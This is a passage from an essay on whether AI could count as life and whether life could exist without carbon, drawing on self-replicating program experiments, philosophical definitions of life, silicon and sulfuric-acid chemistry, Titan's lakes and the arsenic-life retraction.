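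Tegmark's account most clearly treats AI as a new stage of life. A system that can redesign both its hardware and its software, which he calls Life 3.0, can also make a better successor, as Good's argument requires. Life 3.0 could therefore start an intelligence explosion, although a system might also redesign itself slowly and to little effect. Tegmark's definition does not require a machine either, since people who could redesign their bodies as freely as they learn new skills would qualify.

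Assembly theory does not identify a particular event as the singularity. As AI designed new materials and machines, objects with high assembly indices would become more common and more complicated, but under the theory they would all be evidence of the same long process of selection. The theory could be used to detect that something unusual was happening on a planet, but not to tell whether people or programs had designed the objects.

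In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas argues that technology is already part of life. He compares a cochlear implant, an artificial inner ear, with a kidney. Neither can reproduce by itself, but the number of implants grows every year because a larger system of people and machines produces them, just as a body produces kidneys. He concludes that everything with a function is part of life. On this view, AI is a new part of something very old, and a singularity in life would be another merger of replicating things into a larger whole, as in symbiogenesis. But this definition of life also includes hammers and traffic lights, so we learn very little about AI by classifying it as part of life.

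The five accounts give different dates for a singularity in life, and some of them do not involve AI. None of them affects how quickly a machine could improve itself, and a research laboratory that ran without people would be just as disruptive whether biologists classed it as an organism or as equipment.

### Replicating programs from random code

*Computational Life* (2024) supports the computational view with an experiment. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The programming language had only ten instructions, which could move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat steps in a loop. All other bytes did nothing when run.

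In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes, ran it for a limited time, and split it back into two. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers did not reward any behaviour or supply a program that could copy itself.

For a while, very little happened. Then, in some runs, a program appeared that copied itself over its partner. The copies also copied themselves, and soon these replicators filled the memory. The researchers detected this by compressing the memory, since random bytes barely compress while thousands of copies of one program compress very well. Replicators took over within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

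The researchers also checked whether replicators had been present from the start. Only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds. When the researchers planted one hand-written replicator, it took over within that time in 22% of runs. Most lone replicators therefore died out, but a working one present at the start would often have produced an early takeover. Takeovers did not require random mutation, which changed about one byte in 4,000. With no mutation and a fixed order of pairings, about half of the runs still produced a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

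Two years later, some of the same Google team found a simpler explanation for the first part of the process. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that could recognise a single replicator before it spread. It runs a program through five generations, each time with a random partner, repeats this several times, and checks how many of the 64 bytes reliably survive. At least 48 must do so. The detector made it possible to compare the original experiment with blind guessing:

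| Way of producing programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairing programs and running them | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful value among the instructions | 94,000 |

Running the programs was about six times as efficient as guessing with all bytes equally likely. But guessing, which involves no evolution, became far more efficient than either once the researchers made instructions more common. Guessing produces an entirely new program every time, while each pairing in the original method changes only about one or two bytes in every hundred, which might make the comparison unfair. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried changing one byte in 200 at each step. This needed 950 million programs with all bytes equally likely, but only 1.9 million with the best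 mix of bytes, which was still fewer than the original method needed.

A replicator that arises by chance cannot fill the memory unless it meets other programs. When Knierim and colleagues also blocked programs from combining pieces that earlier copying had put together, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. This result weakens part of Agüera y Arcas's case, because he has used his experiment to support the view that life grows more complex through mergers. He acknowledged to MIT's Poggio Lab that the complexity in this system is no greater than random selection can produce. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had found self-replicating programs by random search before Agüera y Arcas's experiment.

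Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of another language, Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. The researchers also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can carry out any computation. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version. A planted replicator spread easily in both versions, but none arose from random code, even after programs had run billions of times. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible 25-byte strings, so even if many of them work, one is unlikely to arise by chance. Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt that life is what happens in a universe where computation is possible, but computation was possible in SUBLEQ and no replicators arose on their own.

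Whether these programs are alive depends on the definition. They meet Tegmark's because they keep their structure and replicate. They fail NASA's because they are not chemical, and Maturana and Varela's because they do not make the computer they run on. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat the arrival of replicators as the transition from "pre-life" to life. Joyce sets a higher standard. In 2013 his laboratory had an evolving system of RNA molecules that copied themselves, and the system contained all the information it needed, but he hesitated to call it life because it had not evolved any new function.

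By Joyce's standard, the random programs show replication and the beginnings of selection. New versions replaced old ones, and different replicators competed for space when the researchers laid the programs out on a grid. Programs evolved more interesting behaviour in Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Some became parasites that used other programs' copying instructions, and their hosts then evolved defences. But Ray started Tierra with a replicator he wrote himself. Nobody has yet evolved anything like the variety of even the simplest bacteria from random code, and none of these programs comes close to general intelligence.

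### Whether anyone should define life

Cleland, a philosopher, and Chyba, an astrobiologist, think all such definitions are premature. They compare defining life today to defining water before chemists understood molecules. People could list water's properties, such as being wet, clear and good to drink, but other liquids might share them, and nobody could show which were essential. Molecular theory later made it possible to identify water as H₂O, a discovery that no analysis of the word "water" could have produced. Biology has no comparable theory of life. All known organisms also share a common ancestor, so scientists cannot tell which of their common features are essential to life and which are accidents of that shared history.

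The Viking landers show how a definition of life can mislead. In 1976 they tested Martian soil for microbes processing nutrients, and the result resembled a positive. Another instrument found no organic molecules, so most scientists decided there was no life. In effect, they had defined life as something made of organic compounds. Cleland and Chyba report that the instrument could probably have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. Their point is that scientists settled the question with a test that was not designed to detect life, and they do not claim that Viking found any.

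They also allow that life, unlike water, may not be a natural category. "Life" might be more like "weed", a word for things that people group together for their own purposes. Cleland returned to this possibility in *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, acknowledging that the phenomena of life may have no objective unity. In that case, no future discovery would settle whether AI is alive.

The philosopher Edouard Machery goes further in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2012), arguing that defining life is either impossible or pointless. A definition has to capture either the everyday concept or a scientific one. He argues that the everyday concept cannot be defined, because psychologists have found that people do not categorize things by checking a list of necessary conditions. Scientists can define a technical concept, but biologists, astronomers and programmers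 need different ones, and no fact makes one of them the definition of life. Machery also notes that people in these debates often propose a technical definition, then reject their rivals' definitions for contradicting common sense, such as the belief that mules are alive.

Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, replies that a definition can be useful without being the only correct one. An astronomer studying a distant planet can detect only gases, so a definition that mentions gases gives the astronomer something to look for. NASA's definition is vague enough to let chemists and geologists work on the same problem. Schoenmakers thus answers the charge that defining life is pointless, but also concedes much of what Machery says, since nobody can use a definition designed for astronomers to prove that a program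 is or isn't alive.

Doctors have faced a similar problem in defining death. When machines could keep a body's heart and lungs working after its brain had stopped, the medical profession adopted brain death as a standard for its own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a decision, not a discovery. People may one day make a similar decision about whether AI is alive, but the label would be a poor guide to the choices that matter most. Someone worried about runaway software needs to know whether it can copy itself, and someone deciding whether a machine has rights would want to know whether it can suffer. Most people kill bacteria without regret even though they are certain that bacteria are alive.

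The chemist Steven Benner, in a *Q&A* on synthetic biology, says that scientists would revise NASA's definition of life at once if they met aliens that fell outside it and talked to them. More than a billion people now talk to language models, but scientists haven't revised the definition. Perhaps people don't want to call something alive just because it can hold a conversation, especially when they know who built it and that it learned to talk from human writing.

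### Whether intelligence has to be alive

An AI that is not alive might still be more intelligent than any person, unless intelligence depends on life. Intelligence is the ability to do things such as solve problems, make predictions and invent, which is different from consciousness, or having experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. The two occur together in people, but a machine could in principle have one without the other. An intelligence explosion requires only intelligence.

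In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues make one of the most direct arguments that a mind needs a living body. It can be set out in steps:

1. A living thing must constantly rebuild itself or die, so some things in its surroundings matter to it.
2. The world contains far more than any creature could take into account. Before solving a problem, the creature has to pick out what is relevant.
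3. An algorithm can work only on a problem that someone has already put into a definite form, with a fixed set of possible moves.
4. So no algorithm can do all the picking out. It has to come from the needs of a body that maintains itself.
5. So a program that has no such body is not a true agent, and it lacks cognition in the full sense.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. AI systems now read disorganised files, decide which ones matter and work out what a vague request means, all of which involves judging relevance. Jaeger can answer that they borrow this judgment from the people who wrote their training texts and rewarded their answers. The judgment may have come from those people, but people also learn much of what matters from parents and teachers. Epoch AI found that the best models struggled to pick out the key results of their own research, which gives the argument some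 support. But better training could remove this weakness, and the finding doesn't show that a metabolism would help.

The first step is more convincing. A language model has no hunger and loses nothing by giving a bad answer, so perhaps nothing matters to it. If "agent" means a being whose goals come from its own need to survive, machines without metabolism are not agents, but they could still pursue goals that people gave them. A machine that designed better machines because its owners asked for them would start the same intelligence explosion as one that wanted to design them.

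Functionalists think that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Agüera y Arcas traces this view to Turing's proof that one universal machine can carry out the computation of any other, given a description of it. The same calculation can therefore run on paper, gears or silicon chips. If thinking is a kind of computation, it shouldn't depend on a particular material either. The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulated mind to think. His objection holds for storms, because wetness depends on real water, but not for arithmetic, because a simulated calculator gives real answers. Much of intelligence seems closer to arithmetic, since a plan or a proof is just as useful if it came from a simulation.

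Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that life and intelligence look like "two sides of the same coin". He defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future", and thinks even bacteria have some, because they must respond to their surroundings to survive. He counts technology as part of life, so he can also call language models intelligent. If life is defined that broadly, the claim that intelligence needs life does not rule out intelligent machines. People who use the claim to cast doubt on AI have a much narrower idea of life.

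Experience is a harder case for functionalists. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that minds grew out of the way cells control their own chemistry. Molecules constantly collide inside a cell, and metabolism organizes this activity and separates the cell from its surroundings. In his later book *Metazoa*, he adds that brains have large-scale electrical rhythms, which influence the cells that produce them. A computer could simulate these rhythms without having them. Godfrey-Smith therefore doubts that a program on ordinary hardware would feel anything, but this leaves open how well it could solve problems.

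The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a similar position. He thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and control the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood sugar, and that feelings are part of how it does this. If so, consciousness may depend on being alive. Seth warns against assuming that machines will become conscious as they become more intelligent, and his warning makes sense only if a machine can be intelligent without being conscious. He and the functionalists can agree that a singularity in Vinge's sense doesn't require the machine to be alive.

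Chalmers offers a thought experiment on the other side, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The person goes on talking and acting as before. If consciousness slowly faded, the person would keep sincerely reporting vivid experiences that were disappearing, and Chalmers finds this hard to believe. The experiment assumes that a chip can replace everything about a neuron that is relevant to consciousness. But a neuron also takes in fuel, clears waste and repairs itself, and anyone who ties experience to metabolism will say those activities are relevant. The person's behaviour cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides agree it would stay the same.

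*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reports Benner's suggestion that metabolism is the use of energy to turn matter from outside a system into part of that system. A data centre uses plenty of energy but does not use it to make new chips from sand. A machine that did so would have a metabolism in this sense without being made of cells, but it would not necessarily be able to feel.

### What the Riemann proof shows

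In November 2026, a machine with no metabolism helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann had suggested in 1859 that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on a single line. The positions of these points determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove his conjecture. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof on 20 November that he found with the company's AI, Claude.

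The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines. The certification matters for the argument about life because a chatbot can seem to understand more than it does, but Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong, regardless of anyone's opinion of Claude.

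Alpöge, a living person, guided the approach, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so some of the reasoning went beyond what he supplied. This is strong evidence against the idea that original work of the highest difficulty needs a living brain at every stage. It also counts against the view, which Agüera y Arcas attributes to the physicist David Deutsch, that nobody could build a truly creative AI without first understanding how general intelligence works. In 2025, Agüera y Arcas wrote that this view would weaken once AI contributed to knowledge in ways that were hard to deny. Claude has now made such a contribution, although engineers still cannot explain in any detail how a model like it reasons.

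Part of Jaeger's argument still holds. Riemann posed the problem, Alpöge chose to work on it, and the rules of Lean fixed what would count as success. Few problems are more clearly defined. Yet the rules of Lean allow an endless number of correct steps, most of them useless, and finding a proof means judging which few are worth taking. Claude's success therefore suggests that a program can judge relevance very well inside a problem that people have set. It doesn't show whether the program could decide for itself that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, or whether it would care about the result.

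The proof is not evidence for or against the claims of Godfrey-Smith and Seth. A proof is equally valid whether or not its author felt anything while writing it, so no mathematical achievement could show whether Claude is conscious.

The proof also does not make Claude any less dependent on living things. Claude learned from mathematics that people had written, and it ran on computers that people had built and kept powered. If those people stopped work, the computers would soon stop too. An intelligence explosion could still begin, since a machine could design a better one without being able to maintain itself. But the explosion would need people to keep it going until machines could also do the mining, building and repair.

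## Whether life could be built without carbon

Claude ran on silicon chips when it worked on the Riemann proof, but chips are not what chemists mean by silicon-based life. Factories make chips by patterning circuits onto slices of silicon crystal. Living things without carbon would have to build themselves from materials on their planet, and the first of them would have had to arise without anyone's help. If that is possible, a mind could do without carbon and still not be artificial. Otherwise, every non-carbon mind must owe its existence to a builder.

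Nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth or made a carbon-free chemistry that sustains itself and evolves. The evidence therefore comes from the known chemistry of the elements, laboratory tests of individual components that an organism unlike those on Earth might need, and computer models.

Life could differ from ours in three ways that people often confuse. It could use another element, such as silicon, for the backbone of its molecules. It could keep carbon but replace water with another liquid. Or it could do without ordinary chemistry altogether, for instance as patterns of electrically charged dust. Most of the recent experiments concern other liquids, which would still leave life with carbon.

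### What carbon does for known life

Life needs a great variety of molecules, many of them large. *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* (Petkowski, Bains and Seager, 2020) explains this variety with two kinds of atom. Atoms of a *scaffold* element join to one another and form the molecule's skeleton. *Heteroatoms*, atoms of other elements, make the molecule react in useful ways. On Earth, carbon is the scaffold, and the heteroatoms include oxygen, nitrogen, sulfur and phosphorus.

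A carbon atom forms four stable bonds. It needs only two to be a link in a chain, so the other two can hold side groups or start a branch. Carbon and hydrogen alone form a practically unlimited number of compounds. Nitrogen atoms don't form long chains, and only three stable compounds consist of nitrogen and hydrogen alone.

Carbon also forms double and triple bonds. In carbon dioxide, the carbon atom forms a double bond with each of two oxygen atoms, which uses all four of its bonds. None are left to link the molecule to its neighbours, so carbon dioxide is a gas. Animals can breathe it out, and plants can take it from the air and build with it again.

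### How silicon differs

Silicon is directly below carbon in the periodic table and, like carbon, usually forms four bonds. The astrophysicist Julius Scheiner suggested in 1891 that it might be a basis for life. But its bond strengths follow a different pattern from carbon's. The table gives the energy needed to break each bond, in kilojoules per mole, from values that Petkowski and colleagues collected.

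| Bond with | Carbon | Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Another atom of the same element | 346 | 222 |
| Hydrogen | 411 | 318 |
| Nitrogen | 305 | 355 |
| Oxygen | 358 | 452 |

Carbon's bond with oxygen is only 12 kilojoules per mole stronger than its bond with another carbon atom, while for silicon the difference is 230. Silicon chains therefore tend to turn into compounds of silicon and oxygen where oxygen is available, including from water.

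Carbon tetrachloride and silicon tetrachloride would both release energy by reacting with water, but the carbon compound lasts for years in water and the silicon compound breaks down almost instantly. Silicon attracts electrons weakly, so in most of its compounds it has a slight positive charge, which attracts the negative hydroxide ions always present in water. A silicon atom can also hold a fifth neighbour, so a hydroxide ion can attach before any other bond has broken, whereas carbon does not form stable compounds with five neighbours.

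Silanes, the compounds of silicon and hydrogen, show the same weakness. They keep for years when pure, and bonds between silicon and hydrogen can survive in pure water. But water quickly destroys them if it contains a trace of alkali, such as the amount that comes off ordinary glass. Disilane, which has two silicon atoms, catches fire by itself in air at 0°C, whereas ethane, its carbon counterpart, can be mixed with oxygen at 200°C without reacting.

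These reactions end in silica, the material of quartz and most sand. Silicon rarely forms stable double bonds, so it cannot form a small, self-contained molecule with two oxygen atoms as carbon does. Instead, each silicon atom bonds to four oxygen atoms and each oxygen atom to two silicon atoms, forming a hard, three-dimensional network. An organism that burned silicon compounds for energy would have to get rid of solid silica, and break it apart again to grow. Making methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen releases about 142 kilojoules per mole, while making the simplest silane from silica and hydrogen requires about 434 kilojoules per mole.

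Life on Earth is based on carbon, even though silicon is the second most abundant element in the crust, after oxygen. Organisms use silicon only in combination with oxygen, as in the glassy shells of the algae called diatoms. Frances Arnold's laboratory evolved a bacterial protein to join silicon to carbon, which no known natural enzyme does. However, the researchers had to supply the silicon in a reactive form, because no enzyme can extract it from rock and prepare it for such a reaction. Their work suggests that evolution could add silicon to carbon molecules, a much smaller change than replacing the carbon.

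### Which liquids would suit silicon

Petkowski and colleagues argue that silicon chemistry is varied, despite an old complaint that it is monotonous. Industrial silicones are monotonous, they point out, but so are most industrial plastics made from carbon. Chemists have made silicon chains with up to 500 bonds in a row and have attached many kinds of side group to shorter ones. Direct silicon copies of carbon molecules often fail. For example, a silicon version of sugar would need a hydrogen atom and an –OH group on the same silicon atom, which nobody has achieved after decades of trying. But silicon forms stable structures that carbon cannot, so a silicon biochemistry would not have to copy ours.

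The harder requirement is a liquid in which this variety can last. Molecules need a liquid to move around and meet in, but the liquid must not destroy them. To compare liquids, the three researchers used a program that took the skeletons of small hydrocarbons, substituted other atoms, and kept the molecules likely to be stable in each liquid. Allowing silicon among the substitutes added very little variety in water, more in concentrated sulfuric acid, and most in very cold liquids such as methane. Their conclusions about each liquid were:

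| Liquid | What happens to silicon compounds | Possible role for silicon in life |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Most break down, often into silica | A rare addition to carbon molecules |
| Ammonia | Most probably break down, though tests are lacking | A rare addition at best |
| Concentrated sulfuric acid | Many survive | A common addition to carbon molecules |
| Liquid methane or nitrogen | Nearly all are stable, but very few dissolve | None, since any life there is implausible |
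| Molten rock | Heat breaks even silicon–oxygen bonds within milliseconds | None |

Silicon compounds can survive better in concentrated sulfuric acid than in water because the two liquids contain different reactive particles. In water, negative ions react with the slightly positive silicon atom, but the reactive particles in the acid are mostly short of electrons, so they combine with atoms that have spare electrons, which silicon lacks. Some silicon-chlorine compounds that water destroys at once last for hours or days in the pure acid.

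The cold liquids fail because they cannot dissolve a wide range of molecules and so cannot bring them together to react. The researchers estimate that liquid nitrogen would dissolve even the simplest silanes only to a few parts per thousand, and a molecule as complex as glycine, the simplest amino acid, to less than one part per million.

Overall, the researchers conclude that life with silicon as its only scaffold is "almost certainly impossible", and that life based mainly on silicon is not plausible in any environment they considered. Their conclusion about water is based on reactions that chemists have measured many times. Their more hopeful conclusion about sulfuric acid is less secure, because nobody has data on how stable silicon's bonds with sulfur or nitrogen are in it, and the researchers describe their examples of biological uses as speculation.

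Other backbones look no better, since sulfur chains hardly branch and boron atoms gather into cage-like clusters. *A Discussion on the Chemical Origins of Life as We Don't Know It* (Rahm, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) records a workshop where chemists, planetary scientists and a philosopher debated stranger possibilities. Two participants have discussed carbon-free chains as a possibility for the clouds of Venus, because sulfur and phosphorus can still form chains when fully combined with oxygen and carbon cannot, but such chains still need laboratory tests. Another participant, Nita Sahai, pointed out that some minerals and metal-oxide ions grow, copy parts of their own structure and respond to their surroundings. These are the best existing examples of lifelike behaviour without carbon, but copying a structure is far short of evolving new abilities.

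### Carbon life in other liquids

Ammonia resembles water more than the other candidates do, but a planet is unlikely to have an ocean of it. Ultraviolet light turns ammonia vapour into nitrogen gas. Oxygen is also more abundant in the universe than nitrogen, so a place with liquid ammonia would almost certainly have water too, and the two mix completely.

Sulfuric acid has much better experimental support. It forms the cloud droplets of Venus, which are about as warm as Earth's surface at heights of 48 to 60 kilometres. The acid turns sugar into black carbon in under a minute, but many other molecules survive in it. According to *The Diversity of Exoplanetary Environments and the Search for Signs of Life* (2025), these include amino acids, the bases that carry the genetic code, and lipids that form small bubbles like cell membranes.

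A genetic system also needs long molecules. Petkowski, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Astrobiological implications of the stability and reactivity of peptide nucleic acid (PNA)*, tested a synthetic relative of DNA that has the same four bases on a protein-like backbone. They dissolved strands six units long in 98% acid, and after 14 days at room temperature, between 0.4% and 28.6% of the material had broken down. The loss varied considerably even between samples of the same strand, perhaps because of impurities. At 50°C, one of the four strands lost about 60% in a day, and at 80°C all four were gone in a day. Cardiff University's *DNA-like molecule could survive conditions akin to clouds of Venus, study finds* gives the temperature range in those clouds as 0°C to 100°C, so this molecule could not serve as a gene there.

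Most proteins must not only survive but also fold into a particular shape to work. Zhang, Dregni and colleagues (2026), in *Peptides adopt stable omega-loop structures in concentrated sulfuric acid*, studied three peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Acid normally helps water split the links in these chains, but 98% sulfuric acid contains almost no water, so the reaction nearly stops. Two of the peptides stayed stable for weeks at room temperature, while the third slowly changed at one end. Magnetic resonance measurements of which atoms lay close together showed that all three folded into loops shaped like the Greek letter omega. Acid molecules seem to hold the loops in place. In water, one of these peptides clumps into fibres instead.

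MIT reports that Adriaan Bax, a specialist in the method who had no part in the work, called the results "important and unexpected". The results remove a serious objection to proteins in acid, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the peptides could do anything, so they go too far in writing that stable structure implies function. The longest peptide had 13 amino acids, while a typical protein has hundreds. The researchers also left out the amino acids that react with the acid. In 2024, some of the same researchers had found that chains of only two amino acids were generally unstable in the acid, so survival depends heavily on the sequence.

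Whether peptides survive in sulfuric acid also depends on how dry the acid is. EarthSky mentions a 2025 study suggesting that the droplets on Venus hold more water and less acid than scientists had thought. More water would help the acid split peptides. Concentrated sulfuric acid may be one of the most common liquids in the galaxy, though it can collect only on planets that have lost most of their water.

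Every molecule in these tests has a carbon skeleton, so the experiments widen the range of places where carbon-based life might exist but provide no evidence that life could exist without carbon.

### The cold lakes of Titan

Saturn's moon Titan has lakes of liquid methane and ethane at about −180°C. A cell there would need a new kind of membrane, because the membranes of cells on Earth would freeze and shatter. A 2015 computer simulation suggested that acrylonitrile, a small carbon compound present in Titan's air, could form flexible bubbles, called *azotosomes*, in liquid methane. But according to a 2020 calculation, acrylonitrile would be more stable as an ordinary crystal by 8 to 17 kilojoules per mole, while the random motion of molecules at Titan's temperature supplies only about 0.75 kilojoules per mole.

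Vu and Hodyss (2026) ran the first laboratory test of whether acrylonitrile forms bubbles called azotosomes, in *Experimental insights into the azotosome hypothesis in Titan's lake fluids*. They put frozen acrylonitrile into liquid ethane or methane at Titan's temperature, warmed the mixtures slowly, and looked for the heat and the changes in scattered light that a new structure would produce. No azotosomes appeared. In methane, the acrylonitrile barely changed, and in ethane it formed a mixed crystal that lasted up to about −107°C. Titan's lakes contain ethane, so this crystal could use up the acrylonitrile before any azotosomes formed.

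The crystal appeared only when the mixture had warmed to between −135°C and −130°C, more than 40 degrees warmer than Titan's surface. Vu and Hodyss expect it to form in the lakes too, because a similar crystal of benzene and ethane forms within a day at Titan's temperature, but they have not yet measured how fast this one forms. They also tested only one way for the substances to meet. NASA's *Are Titan’s Lakes Teeming with Primitive Cells?* describes another, in which methane rain provides the energy. Drops would hit a film on the lake and throw up a mist of coated droplets, which would gain a second layer as they landed. Nobody has tried this in a laboratory. In Science News's *One possible recipe for life on Titan is a bust*, Vu says that life on Titan might not need azotosomes at all.

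Cold is a problem for chemistry as well as for membranes. The speed of a reaction depends on the ratio of its energy barrier to the energy of random motion, which is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole on Earth and 0.78 on Titan. A reaction that takes three minutes at room temperature has a barrier of roughly 87 kilojoules per mole, which is 35 times the energy of random motion on Earth and about 111 times that on Titan. Each increase of one in this ratio slows the reaction by a factor of about 2.7, so the increase of 76 would make it about 10³³ times slower on Titan, where it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

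Workshop participants suggested two ways around this. The first is quantum tunnelling, in which electrons and hydrogen atoms, because they are so light, pass through an energy barrier they lack the energy to get over. Tunnelling matters more as other reactions slow down. The second is that life on Titan might use hydrogen bonds, weak attractions like those between water molecules, where life on Earth uses ordinary chemical bonds. Some hydrogen bonds would form and break within minutes on Titan.

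The chemist Martin Rahm thinks that anything alive on Titan's surface would probably be solid, since so little dissolves in the lakes. Crystals might store information in their defects, and softer regions might take in small molecules as food. Paul Rimmer replied that a solid may preserve its structure too well. Parts locked in place cannot easily form new arrangements, and natural selection has little variation to act on if the crystal's packing determines the whole structure. Rahm can show that small molecules move through some crystals, but nobody has a working model of heredity in a crystal.

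### Life without ordinary chemistry

The best-known proposal of this kind concerns plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into charged particles. Dust grains in a plasma also become charged, so they push and pull on one another. In 2007, Vadim Tsytovich and colleagues simulated many such grains. Johnston (2007) reports in *Helices swirl in space-dust simulations* that the grains first formed cylinders, some of which twisted into spirals. A spiral's width could switch between two values along its length, which might store information much as a sequence of letters does. Some spirals divided into two, and some seemed to change over time into sturdier forms.

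Tsytovich said that these structures had all the properties needed to be candidates for inorganic living matter. NASA's definition would exclude them because it requires life to be "chemical", but Tegmark's might include them, since they keep their complexity and replicate. But the researchers assumed that grains attract at some distances and repel at others, and the spirals followed from that assumption. Experiments on other dusty plasmas have produced simple spirals, but when Johnston wrote, nobody had produced spirals that divide and carry information in a laboratory. Even in the simulation, a spiral that splits in two falls far short of a lineage in which useful differences accumulate over many generations.

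Rahm has imagined a solid organism that has evolved into something like a running program, with all its complexity in the movements of electrons. From outside, it might look like an imperfect crystal. He offers this as speculation, and no simulation or experiment yet supports it.

### The arsenic case

Unfamiliar life is hard to recognise, and researchers who hope to find it can mistake something ordinary for it. A clear example is a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon, then at the NASA Astrobiology Institute, and colleagues, which *Science* published online on 2 December 2010. They had studied GFAJ-1, a bacterium from the salty, arsenic-rich mud of Mono Lake in California. The Scientist's *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists* summarises their claim that the bacterium could grow with arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in the backbone of its DNA.

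This would have been a much smaller departure than silicon life, because the bacterium still had carbon molecules and lived in water. It would have replaced phosphorus with arsenic, the element directly below it in the periodic table. But phosphorus is essential to all known life, and NASA advertised a press conference about a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the announcement set off online rumours that the agency had discovered aliens.

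Chemists immediately objected that a DNA backbone containing arsenic should be unstable. They also suspected that phosphate had contaminated the experiments, as Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) explains. A bacterium could then have grown on a little leftover phosphorus while tolerating the arsenic around it. Finding arsenic in a DNA sample would not prove that it was part of the backbone either, since it might only be stuck to the sample.

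In 2012, *Science* published two independent studies that failed to confirm the claim. They found that GFAJ-1 tolerated arsenic extraordinarily well but did not rely on it to live or reproduce, and that its DNA did not contain arsenic in place of phosphorus. *Science* did not retract the original paper until 24 July 2025. Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* attributes the delay to the journal's earlier policy of retracting papers only for fraud or misconduct, which nobody alleged here. The journal now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusion.

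Wolfe-Simon and her co-authors protested the retraction, and scientists still disagree about it. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Chemistry World that *Science* should have acted much earlier and that guidelines would have allowed it. Another scientist, Kee, would have left the paper in place with links to the replies. In *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good*, Sanders (2025) blames reviewers, editors and journalists as well as the authors. The attacks on Wolfe-Simon drove her out of science, and she returned only part-time in 2024.

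In 2010, researchers announced that bacteria were using arsenic before their experiments had ruled out that the bacteria were merely surviving it. The same distinction applies to the work on Venus. A peptide's survival in sulfuric acid shows only that the acid does not destroy it, not that the peptide could take part in a living chemistry there.

### The charge of carbon chauvinism

The astronomer Carl Sagan called himself a "carbon chauvinist", and others use the phrase to accuse people of taking the one kind of life they have seen for the only kind. In the discussion that Rahm and colleagues record, Cleland argues that the imaginations of theoretical chemists are Earth-centric, and that a reaction that fails under conditions here might work under conditions elsewhere that nobody yet understands. She would rather missions look for anomalies, things that behave partly like life and partly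 not, than for a fixed list of signs. Valentina Erastova, a chemist at the workshop, concluded that a probe should go where scientists can best predict the chemistry that would occur without life, because an anomaly will stand out there, even if other places are richer in carbon compounds.

Chemists answer that their case for carbon rests on chemistry that is the same everywhere, not on the example of life on Earth. Silicon bonds as strongly with oxygen on other planets as it does here, and oxygen is abundant throughout the universe. *Hydrogen Bonds and Life in the Universe* gives a different argument for carbon and its usual partners. Large molecules need hydrogen bonds to fold and to recognise one another, and an element can provide the hydrogen for such a bond only if it attracts electrons more strongly than hydrogen does. Few elements do, and silicon is not one of them. The most suitable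 ones that are also common are carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

This answer is very strong for life in water. Rimmer calls substituting silicon for carbon or arsenic for phosphorus in water "unchemical", the chemist's equivalent of "unphysical", but says the substitutes might work in another liquid. Petkowski and colleagues checked the most plausible liquids and found none in which silicon could replace carbon, but they could not check conditions that nobody has thought of. Carbon is therefore the most likely basis for life that arises by itself, though Cleland is right that space probes should not be designed to detect only carbon-based life.

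None of these arguments counts against silicon machines, because engineers do the work that nature would have to do for silicon-based life. Chip manufacturers heat quartz with carbon in a furnace to strip away the oxygen, a step no organism can perform. They then purify the silicon and seal the finished circuits away from water. If non-carbon minds exist anywhere, they are more likely to be machines that carbon-based beings built, or the successors of such machines, than creatures that evolved from rock.

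## Whether intelligent life elsewhere would have its own singularity

Because "artificial" and "non-carbon" are separate properties, they can combine in four ways. The table gives an example of each, one of them imaginary:

| | Carbon | Not carbon |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved** | Humans | An imagined silicon species |
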